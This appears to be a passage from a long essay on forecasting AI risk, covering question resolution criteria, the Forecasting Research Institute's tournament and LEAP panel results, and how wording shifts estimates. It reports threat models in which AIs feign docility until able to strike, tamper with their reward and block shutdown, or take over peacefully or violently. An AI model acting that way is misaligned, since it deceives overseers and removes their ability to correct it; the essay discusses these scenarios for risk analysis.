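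More facts would help, such as whether the unemployed live comfortably on a public income or in poverty while the owners of AI companies keep the gains, and whether police and soldiers are still people who could refuse an order. But two resolvers who agree on every fact can still disagree about the answer. Suppose each rates the changes on a scale where positive numbers are improvements. One gives the medicine +6, the surveillance −2 and the unemployment −3, for a total of +1, and chooses Futurama. The other gives the medicine and unemployment the same ratings but the surveillance −6, for a total of −3, and chooses AI-Dystopia.

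The resolvers also need a baseline to compare this world with. People in 2050 might be healthier and richer than people in 2024 but still worse off than they would have been in a 2050 without AI.

The three sets of rules could treat this case differently. Metaculus' administrators would have to pick a world or annul the question. Manifold's moderators could vote three to two either way. In the creator's market, the price might be 55% for Futurama and 45% for AI-Dystopia, and the creator could follow the higher price or split the outcome. A trader there asked for examples of "great harm", and the reply listed mass unemployment and a surveillance state, but only if AI did not do enough good to cancel them out. The resolver would therefore still have to weigh the harm against the good.

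The date can also change the answer. Unemployment in 2050 might prove temporary, or the surveillance might have led by 2150 to a dictatorship that nobody can remove. If AIs became autonomous and benevolent in 2090, Futurama could be the right answer for 2050 and Singularia for 2150. In one version of Paperclipalypse, the AIs pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike, so a resolver in 2050 could mistake the early stage of that world for Futurama. The creator of the moderators' market suggests that 2050 is plausibly too early for a correct resolution. Metaculus and Manifold use dates a century apart, so a gap between Metaculus' probability for a world and Manifold's price for it is not necessarily a disagreement.

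### Dates that follow the arrival of AGI

A question writer can set a date relative to an event, such as the arrival of AGI, instead of choosing a calendar year. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about what the world might be like at that point, including how much power AI companies will hold and whether some scientific advances will backfire. The questions apply to 2035 if AGI arrives in 2030, and to 2065 if it arrives in 2060. This lets forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive compare their views of its consequences. If the date were fixed at 2050, one forecaster might be picturing a world that has had AGI for twenty years and another a world that has never had it.

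As with other questions that count from an official arrival, a delay in recognising AGI also delays the date these questions describe. If nobody stages the required tests until three years after a capable system exists, the questions will in practice describe the world eight years after AGI instead of five. The resolution dates are also uncertain. The two readings of Metaculus' July 2026 median for the first general AI system would put them in late 2035 or late 2037. Metaculus gives the series an end date of 2 January 2036, which is presumably a placeholder, since AGI would have to arrive by the start of 2031 for the five years to be over by then. If AGI never arrives, the questions will have no starting date.

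Unless a question states otherwise, forecasters in the series must assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. This avoids the problem that nobody would be left to resolve the questions, but it means the forecasts exclude futures in which AGI causes extinction. For example, a forecaster might think AGI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and, if it does not, a 50% chance of benefiting most people. She should enter 50%, although she gives only a 40% chance overall to most people benefiting. Anyone who reads the series as a general forecast of life after AGI will therefore be too optimistic.

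### Counting deaths

Other question writers set a numerical threshold instead of judging whole societies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. With about 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million, and extinction would leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million. The extinction threshold is slightly odd because a few thousand people could still be alive and, in principle, able to record that it had been met.

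Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a threshold between these two. A question by a user named Tamay asks whether an AI catastrophe will reduce the human population by 95% or more, and it counts only if an AI catastrophe happens. A 95% reduction would leave about 400 million people, enough to keep some institutions going and perhaps to resolve the question, which is due in June 2101.

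To get an overall probability from Tamay's question in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, a reader has to combine it with related questions. When 226 people had forecast on it, the median was 68%. At that time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% in some five-year period by 2100. Their median forecast that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to an AI failure was 37%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 7.5% for an AI catastrophe that kills nearly everyone.

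This calculation works only if all three questions concern the same catastrophe. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* noted that there could be more than one by 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. The result is also unstable. After 241 people had forecast, the median on the 95% question had dropped to 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%, and the same calculation with this median gives 5%. Only fifteen more people had forecast, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few active users may have caused much of the change.

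A headcount is useful because people with opposite values can agree on it. Two resolvers who disagree about whether the mixed 2050 is a dystopia would quickly agree that less than a tenth of humanity has died. The thresholds also have a clear order, since an event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive has also passed the 95% mark.

The cause of the deaths is harder to settle than their number. The tournament used a "but-for" test for nuclear weapons, which counted deaths if they would have been extremely unlikely without the weapons' substantial involvement during the preceding year. This included deaths from a nuclear winter as well as from the blasts. If reasonable people disagreed, a panel of experts would decide. A test like this is difficult to apply to AI. If terrorists release a virus that an AI helped them design, the panel would have to estimate whether they could have done so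 without the AI. If an AI system launches nuclear missiles, the same deaths count under both AI and nuclear weapons, so adding up the risks by cause would count them twice.

The time limit also excludes some slow catastrophes. If a series of AI-related disasters killed 1.9% of the population each year, about 9% of the people alive at the start of any five-year period would die during it. That is below the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, even though nearly a third of the original population would be dead after twenty years.

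The largest omission from these questions is any bad future in which people survive. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that analysts of existential risk are at least as concerned about similarly bad outcomes that do not involve extinction. She considers definitions based on extinction, on the loss of value (actual or expected) and on the loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) attributes a definition of the last kind to the philosopher Toby Ord, covering both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could meet this definition even if it caused no unusual deaths. Nick Bostrom's definition is broader in another way, because it covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under his definition, a future in which machine descendants had good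 lives might count as a success even if a census found no humans left.

### Why one study left out dystopia

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get closer to these philosophical definitions. It brought together eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven skeptics, and asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines this as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualifies if, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars (roughly 1% of its actual 2022 level) or the human population stays below one million.

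In the comments on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), Josh Rosenberg explained why the team left out dystopia. The team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but after expert interviews and several rounds of discussion, it could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them.

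The collapse clause would take a million years to check, but it passes Tetlock's test because a clairvoyant could look ahead and report whether output ever recovered. Dystopia, which was rejected as too hard to resolve, fails the test because a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the next million years would still need a definition of the word to say whether they amounted to one.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition misses most of what he fears. He expected the economy to grow massively during an AI takeover, and thought whoever was in power would probably keep some humans around. He estimated that only about a quarter of existential catastrophes from AI takeover would meet the institute's criteria. A forecaster who shared his views and saw a 24% chance of such a catastrophe would therefore report only 6%, which would greatly understate her concern.

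Greenblatt describes several takeovers that the definition excludes. In one, AIs kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, then leave the survivors a tiny share of a vast economy. In another, they gain control of a powerful country and slowly build influence through trade and diplomacy, without a massacre. In a third, they acquire legal rights and come to own almost everything through their own work. Greenblatt admits that people might disagree about how bad the last two are, because humans could go on living full lives. He counts them as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose control of its long-run future.

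Rosenberg replied that the team had checked its findings with a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The gap between the groups remained very large, with a median of 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. The concerned group's 32% is some evidence against Greenblatt's picture, since it suggests that members gave enormous loss of life a substantial probability.

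This addresses the worry that the disagreement was only about whether an AI could kill the last few survivors, but not Greenblatt's main point, because takeovers without mass death also fail the 60% test. Even his violent scenario could fail it, since 3 billion deaths would be about 37% of humanity. Rosenberg largely accepted this. He said the team still wanted better wording for takeover and existential catastrophe, and suggested focusing the definition on control of resources and power.

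### Attempts to measure dystopia

The study included two substitutes for the missing clause, one based on well-being and one on control. In a survey of long-term outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to push human well-being below 4 out of 10 on an "Average Life Evaluation" scale. For a large drop in well-being by 2100 because of human misuse of AI, the concerned group's median was 2% and the skeptics' was 4%. But on existential catastrophe, the concerned group's median was more than 150 times as high as the skeptics'. The survey's outcomes were mutually exclusive, so a world that AI had wiped out could not also count as one with low well-being, which probably held the concerned group's 2% down a little. Still, some people who dismiss extinction evidently don't expect AI to go well.

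A score below 4 is much easier to check than "dystopia", but the result can depend on whether the score is a mean or a median. Suppose 70% of people rate their lives at 3 and the other 30%, who own the machines, rate theirs at 8. The mean is 4.5, above the threshold, but the median is 3, below it. The choice of measure would therefore decide how the question resolves for a society with a small, contented elite, which is close to what Aaronson and Barak mean by AI-Dystopia. Rosenberg described the measure as a median in his comments, although the scale has "average" in its name.

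The mixed 2050 would probably not count under either version, because cheap medicine and a decent public income could keep most people above 4. That may be the right answer, but scores can also be misleadingly high. People who fear the government may not tell its survey-takers the truth, and people who have known nothing but surveillance may not rate their lives lower because of it. A severe recession could also meet the threshold by bringing scores below 4 for three years, though few people would call that a dystopia unless it lasted. Resolvers would then have to decide whether AI was the cause, and one trader on Manifold doubted that anyone could separate the effects of AI from those of automation in general.

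To measure loss of control, the institute asked participants by what year they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, and was at least as dominant over people as people had been over other species in 2023. This question covers a peaceful takeover, which a count of deaths would miss, but it also covers futures that many people would welcome. Greenblatt asked about humans who defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Rosenberg agreed that the wording allows for good outcomes in the first case and is ambiguous in the second. Some participants did not see displacement as necessarily bad.

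Greenblatt suggested another test: whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This test concerns only power, so a perfectly loyal AI army might meet it. He therefore added that the AIs must not be successors people intended, or must be so badly misaligned that the people who appointed them would regret it. With that addition, the question again depends on people's values, though those of a narrower group.

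Neither substitute deals well with lasting authoritarian rule by humans. A question writer could use a published index of democracy and ask whether most people will live under dictatorships for fifty consecutive years. The resolver could check the number but would need half a century of data, and an authoritarian world government might not allow anyone to publish the index.

Applying the various definitions to the same futures shows how differently they sort them.

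| Future | More than 10% die in five years | Population falls by 95% | Extinction or million-year collapse | Well-being below 4/10 | AI displaces humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed 2050 | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| AIs kill 3 billion people in a year and the survivors live well | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AIs gain power peacefully through work and trade | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
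| Permanent human dictatorship with AI police | No | No | No | Depends on honest surveys | No |
| People choose to become machines | Depends on who counts as human | Depends on who counts as human | Depends on who counts as human | Probably not | Unclear |

The dictatorship is the hardest case for all of these measures, and a panel of judges might handle it better. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about a resolution council's best estimate of the computing power used in the largest AI training run. That figure exists, even if companies keep it secret. Rosenberg and colleagues used a panel for something vaguer, the arrival of "powerful AI" that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It counts as having arrived when more than 60% of a standing panel of US economists agree that it has. Judges could vote in the same way on whether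 AI has produced a dystopia, and forecasters would at least know the exact statement and the required majority in advance.

They would also have to trust the judges. One of the study's questions was whether there would be a theoretical solution by 2030 to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide. A positive answer would have cut that group's median estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2% but left the skeptics' estimate unchanged. The skeptics may have doubted the value of theory no matter who judged it, though Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group largely distrusted the other's analyses. A panel on dystopia would have a harder job, because no profession has special authority on how much surveillance people should accept in exchange for a cheap cure.

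## What surveys and tournaments say, and the reasons forecasters give

Before its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people with opposing views on the risk of human extinction to persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

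### The 2022 tournament

Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both while working in teams. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments, and the institute offered prizes for good explanations. Outcomes after 2030 would come too late for scoring, so for questions about those dates the institute also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and gave higher scores for more accurate predictions.

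Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI-caused outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
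| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

For 2100, the superforecasters' extinction median is 18% of their catastrophe median, and the experts' is 25%. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but these suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about how likely such a disaster would be to lead to extinction.

Although their figures were low, the superforecasters still took the danger from AI seriously. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice the chance of one caused by AI, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

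Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates themselves. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their advantage may come more from knowing one another than from insight into AI.

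The results also depend on who took part. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute had trouble recruiting experts, and those who agreed to spend months debating extinction were probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Commenters also noted that the 95% interval around the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was narrow, with an upper end only about twice the lower. That interval measures how much the median might vary with a different sample of superforecasters, not how uncertain each of them was.

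After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. With a deadline of 2200, the medians were 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts, so the experts' figure was only a little over twice the superforecasters'.

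This could mean that much of the disagreement is about timing, but some of the apparent increase may come from the new question being broader, since it was not limited to extinction caused by AI. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a median of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, the same as their answer with AGI assumed.

### Why four months of debate changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, because their views should then have converged as they shared what they knew. They think it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so about distant dates because no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they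 report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long range.

A more charitable explanation for that pattern is that someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people, perhaps in the 2040s, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, though people who spend most of their time with those who agree with them often make this mistake.

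Participants gave simpler explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and many of their notes seemed hastily written. Another doubted that written comments were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Dropout was also higher among the experts (51%) than among the superforecasters (19%), so the tournament lost many of the people best placed to explain the case for concern.

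Better discussion would probably not have closed the gap between the two groups. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study engaged with each other's arguments at much greater length and still barely converged. Accuracy so far doesn't show which group to believe either, because the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

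### Reasons for low and high estimates

The teams' summaries record the forecasters' arguments. Some participants gave low estimates because disasters that kill a tenth of humanity are very rare and nothing has yet wiped out the species. They started from a tiny base rate and saw little reason to depart from it. One reply is that no past century contained machines more capable than people. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which also threatened our ancestors, but weak evidence about a new technology. Superforecasters seem to have accepted much of this reply, since their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.0043% from natural causes and almost ninety times as high from AI.

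Others doubted that AI would advance quickly enough to matter. They argued that making existing kinds of models larger would not lead to AGI without at least one scientific breakthrough, the timing of which is unpredictable. They also noted that earlier predictions of imminent AGI had failed. One team thought that hackers, hostile states and saboteurs would slow development or temporarily reverse it.

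Participants on the other side noted that progress had already been faster than many experts forecast. One listed several systems from 2022 that wrote code, solved mathematics problems or made images, and thought most researchers a decade earlier would have considered them very unlikely by then. Progress since the tournament has strengthened that reply. The argument from slow change also supports a forecast for 2030 much better than one for 2100, because a technology that arrives thirty years late would still leave decades before 2100 in which things could go wrong.

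The most common argument against extinction was logistical. One team observed that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the wider world. To bring humanity below 5,000, an AI would have to hunt down people in deserts and jungles and on small islands who pose no threat to it. The best answer is that an AI might kill them without hunting them. It could lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to prevent corrosion, or chill the planet to cool its computers, and either change would kill remote people along with everyone else. These examples are speculative and require enormous power over the environment, so the logistical argument is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. It does little to explain why superforecasters also gave a much lower figure for catastrophe, which leaves up to 90%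 of people alive.

Many participants expected society to respond, because people are strongly motivated to stay alive and several armed powers would try to stop an AI that was seizing mines, robot factories and chip supplies. They thought governments could also regulate dangerous systems, or refuse to put AI in charge of critical ones. Participants with higher estimates replied that organisations will hand over control because doing so is so much more efficient, that a sudden jump in ability would leave no time for regulation, and that a single careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. One team thought an AI might not even need weapons, given how much the pandemic had disrupted supply chains.

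The outcome depends a lot on whether a serious but survivable accident comes first. There would then be some reason for optimism, because disasters have often led to stricter safety rules. But the warning would come too late if an AI behaved well until it could win, as in one version of Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse.

Both sides could also appeal to what happens when a more intelligent species meets a less intelligent one. One team on the low side said that nobody would expect an AGI to exterminate the world's raccoons, and that it would have no more reason to exterminate tribes in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. But people have wiped out many species without hating them, often just by clearing the land where they lived. Raccoons survive because they do well in places people have built, and humans might not be as lucky. Still, the comparison has a serious weakness as an argument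 for high risk, because other animals had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers choose how to train an AI and can test it before they release it.

Some participants saw no reason for an AI to want to harm people. They said it might prefer to control people, who could be useful to it, or look for resources in space, where a machine has advantages over a living body. Participants with higher estimates answered that an AI could do harm without wanting to. One team's AI expert argued that an AI that learns to seek reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do the work. People who notice will want to modify the AI or shut it down, and a sufficiently capable system would foresee this. It could then protect its reward only by preventing them from interfering.

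The argument depends on each of those steps. An AI might not pursue reward so single-mindedly, and developers might catch the tampering while the system is still too weak to resist. Participants with lower forecasts also expected safety research to grow and AI to help with it. Their opponents thought safety research was falling behind and that developers might get only a few chances to correct a fast-improving system.

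AI researchers in general divide along similar lines. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as a potentially uncontrollable agent. In the survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Most (63%) had no more than heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival.

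The least worried respondents also knew the least about such concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the correlation doesn't show that reading would change a skeptic's mind. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

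### An expert panel with a longer life

The tournament stopped collecting forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. It is planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them.

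*Introducing LEAP* breaks the panel down into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to represent the United States. This recruitment is broader than the tournament's, which needed experts willing to argue for months, but people who answer monthly surveys about AI are still an unusual group. The four professions gave similar forecasts on most questions, though individuals within each profession often disagreed. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

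One of the first questions described three levels of progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. A moderate scenario lies between them. LEAP panelists will settle the question themselves at the end of 2030 by choosing the scenario that best matches the world, and participants had to predict what percentage would choose each one. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

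The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute then corrected its wording. Two panelists with very different beliefs could both enter 23%. One might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid", so she sees no chance of a majority for it. The other might see a 23% chance of a world so changed that everyone will choose "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. He would enter 23% if he reported the average share he expects.

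*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. Under the "best match" wording, a panelist who expects far less progress than that still has to count it as slow, because no option fits better. The vote will also take place about two years after the monthly surveys are due to end, so the institute will have to bring the panel back, and those who return may not be typical of those who forecast.

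### The date of AGI, given that it comes

In April and May 2026 the institute applied the same kind of rule to AGI, asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the probability at 80%. Asked when this would happen if it happened at all, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047.

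The dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100, so it would be wrong to quote them as "experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050". Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

| Panel agrees that AGI exists by | If it agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

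The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the experts' probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057, so the condition makes the median look about seven years earlier. This estimate is approximate because it treats the medians as if they came from one person.

The condition also means that the median date does not reflect how likely experts think AGI is to arrive this century. An expert who puts that chance at only 10% must still say when AGI would arrive if it did. If she answers 2060, her answer counts as much towards the median as that of a colleague who is certain that AGI is coming.

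Having the panel resolve the question helps participants, because they know the group whose judgement they are predicting. But someone who answered at age 40 in 2026 would be 114 in 2100, so for late dates participants must predict the opinions of successors nobody has chosen. Agreement may also come later than the first qualifying system, because checking every non-physical occupation would take a long time.

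Unlike the tournament's participants, the panel's members have changed their views. The institute asked them in mid-2025, and again nine months later, how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Events may have narrowed the disagreement when months of argument could not, although agreeing that AI will be important is presumably easier than agreeing that it will be deadly.

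### Severe harm in slow and rapid worlds

In May and June 2026, LEAP participants forecast the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, using the same 10% threshold as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

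For 2100, the slow figure is close to what superforecasters gave in 2022, and the rapid one is close to what AI experts gave. Different expectations about the rate of progress can't fully explain the gap between the two groups in the tournament, because the experts' median for extinction was still six times the superforecasters' when both assumed AGI by 2070. The 23% and 28% from the scenario question can't be used as weights to combine the LEAP figures into one overall risk, because they are shares of a vote.

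Even the difference between 2% and 10% is not due to faster AI alone. A world with rapid progress by 2030 is probably also one where companies race harder or governments restrain them less, and a forecaster may consider those conditions when she raises her estimate. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed adds to the danger by giving society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

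Experts and superforecasters do expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

Another LEAP question covers an outcome close to dystopia. It is resolved using the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which classified two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight will also be classified as authoritarian by 2040. A government that turned authoritarian for only a few years would count, so the forecast is about democratic decline rather than a dictatorship that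 nobody can remove.

### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, it asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues report median estimates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

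An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, so the gap shouldn't reflect the time businesses need to adopt the technology, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. A likelier explanation is that people think of surgeons, teachers and other hard cases when they read "occupation", and of the kind of thing computers already do when they read "task". Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the answers.

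Both medians were earlier than in the previous year's survey, one by 13 years (from 2060) and the other by 48 (from 2164). Because both shifts are in the same direction, the surveys are better evidence that researchers' expectations moved earlier than they are for any particular date. Even when the definition stays the same, asking the question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

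Answers to the 2023 survey's extinction questions conflict in a similar way. One question asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species, and the median was 5%. Another asked for the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways the first could come true, so its probability can't be higher. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Neither figure is comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction, because the survey also counts outcomes in which humanity survives but loses power.

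"Catastrophic" covers an even wider range of outcomes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes if current trends continued. The examples of catastrophic harm included $100 billion in damage, the collapse of democratic norms and a million deaths, which is about one eight-hundredth of the number the tournament required. These examples make the result less alarming than it first sounds beside LEAP's figures.

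People can agree with statements that seem to conflict. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a headline based on only one would misrepresent the respondents who hold both.

The largest effect of wording came from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the risk of extinction as odds of "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, estimates fell by a factor of about a million, enough to turn 2% into one in 50 million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

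Commenters disagreed about the cause. People mostly see percentages for fairly likely events, such as an election result, and odds for rare ones, such as winning a lottery, so the format alone might suggest what size of number is reasonable. The examples of very unlikely events may instead have pulled the answers down. One commenter proposed testing this by giving some people percentages with examples of rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of death by lightning, and others odds with examples of common ones, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails. If the format is responsible, the second group should still give lower estimates.

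Most people probably had no number in mind until someone asked, so neither the one-in-tens-of-millions answer nor the percentage is good evidence of what the public really believes. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, and the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 shows that they could give very small percentages. But the commenter who raised the issue pointed out that an effect smaller than a factor of a million could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by even a factor of ten, their 3% for extinction by 2100 would become 0.3%, slightly below what the superforecasters gave in percentages.

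## How accurate earlier forecasts have been

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also asked about much nearer dates, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Those results show who was right about the first three years. Using them to decide whom to believe about 2100 requires assuming that the same people will keep being right for another 75 years.

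### The tournament's first results

The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. AI progress surprised both superforecasters and experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

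| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate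 technology. Their greater accuracy on AI is therefore weak evidence that they understood it better, since a general habit of expecting fast change would have produced the same pattern.

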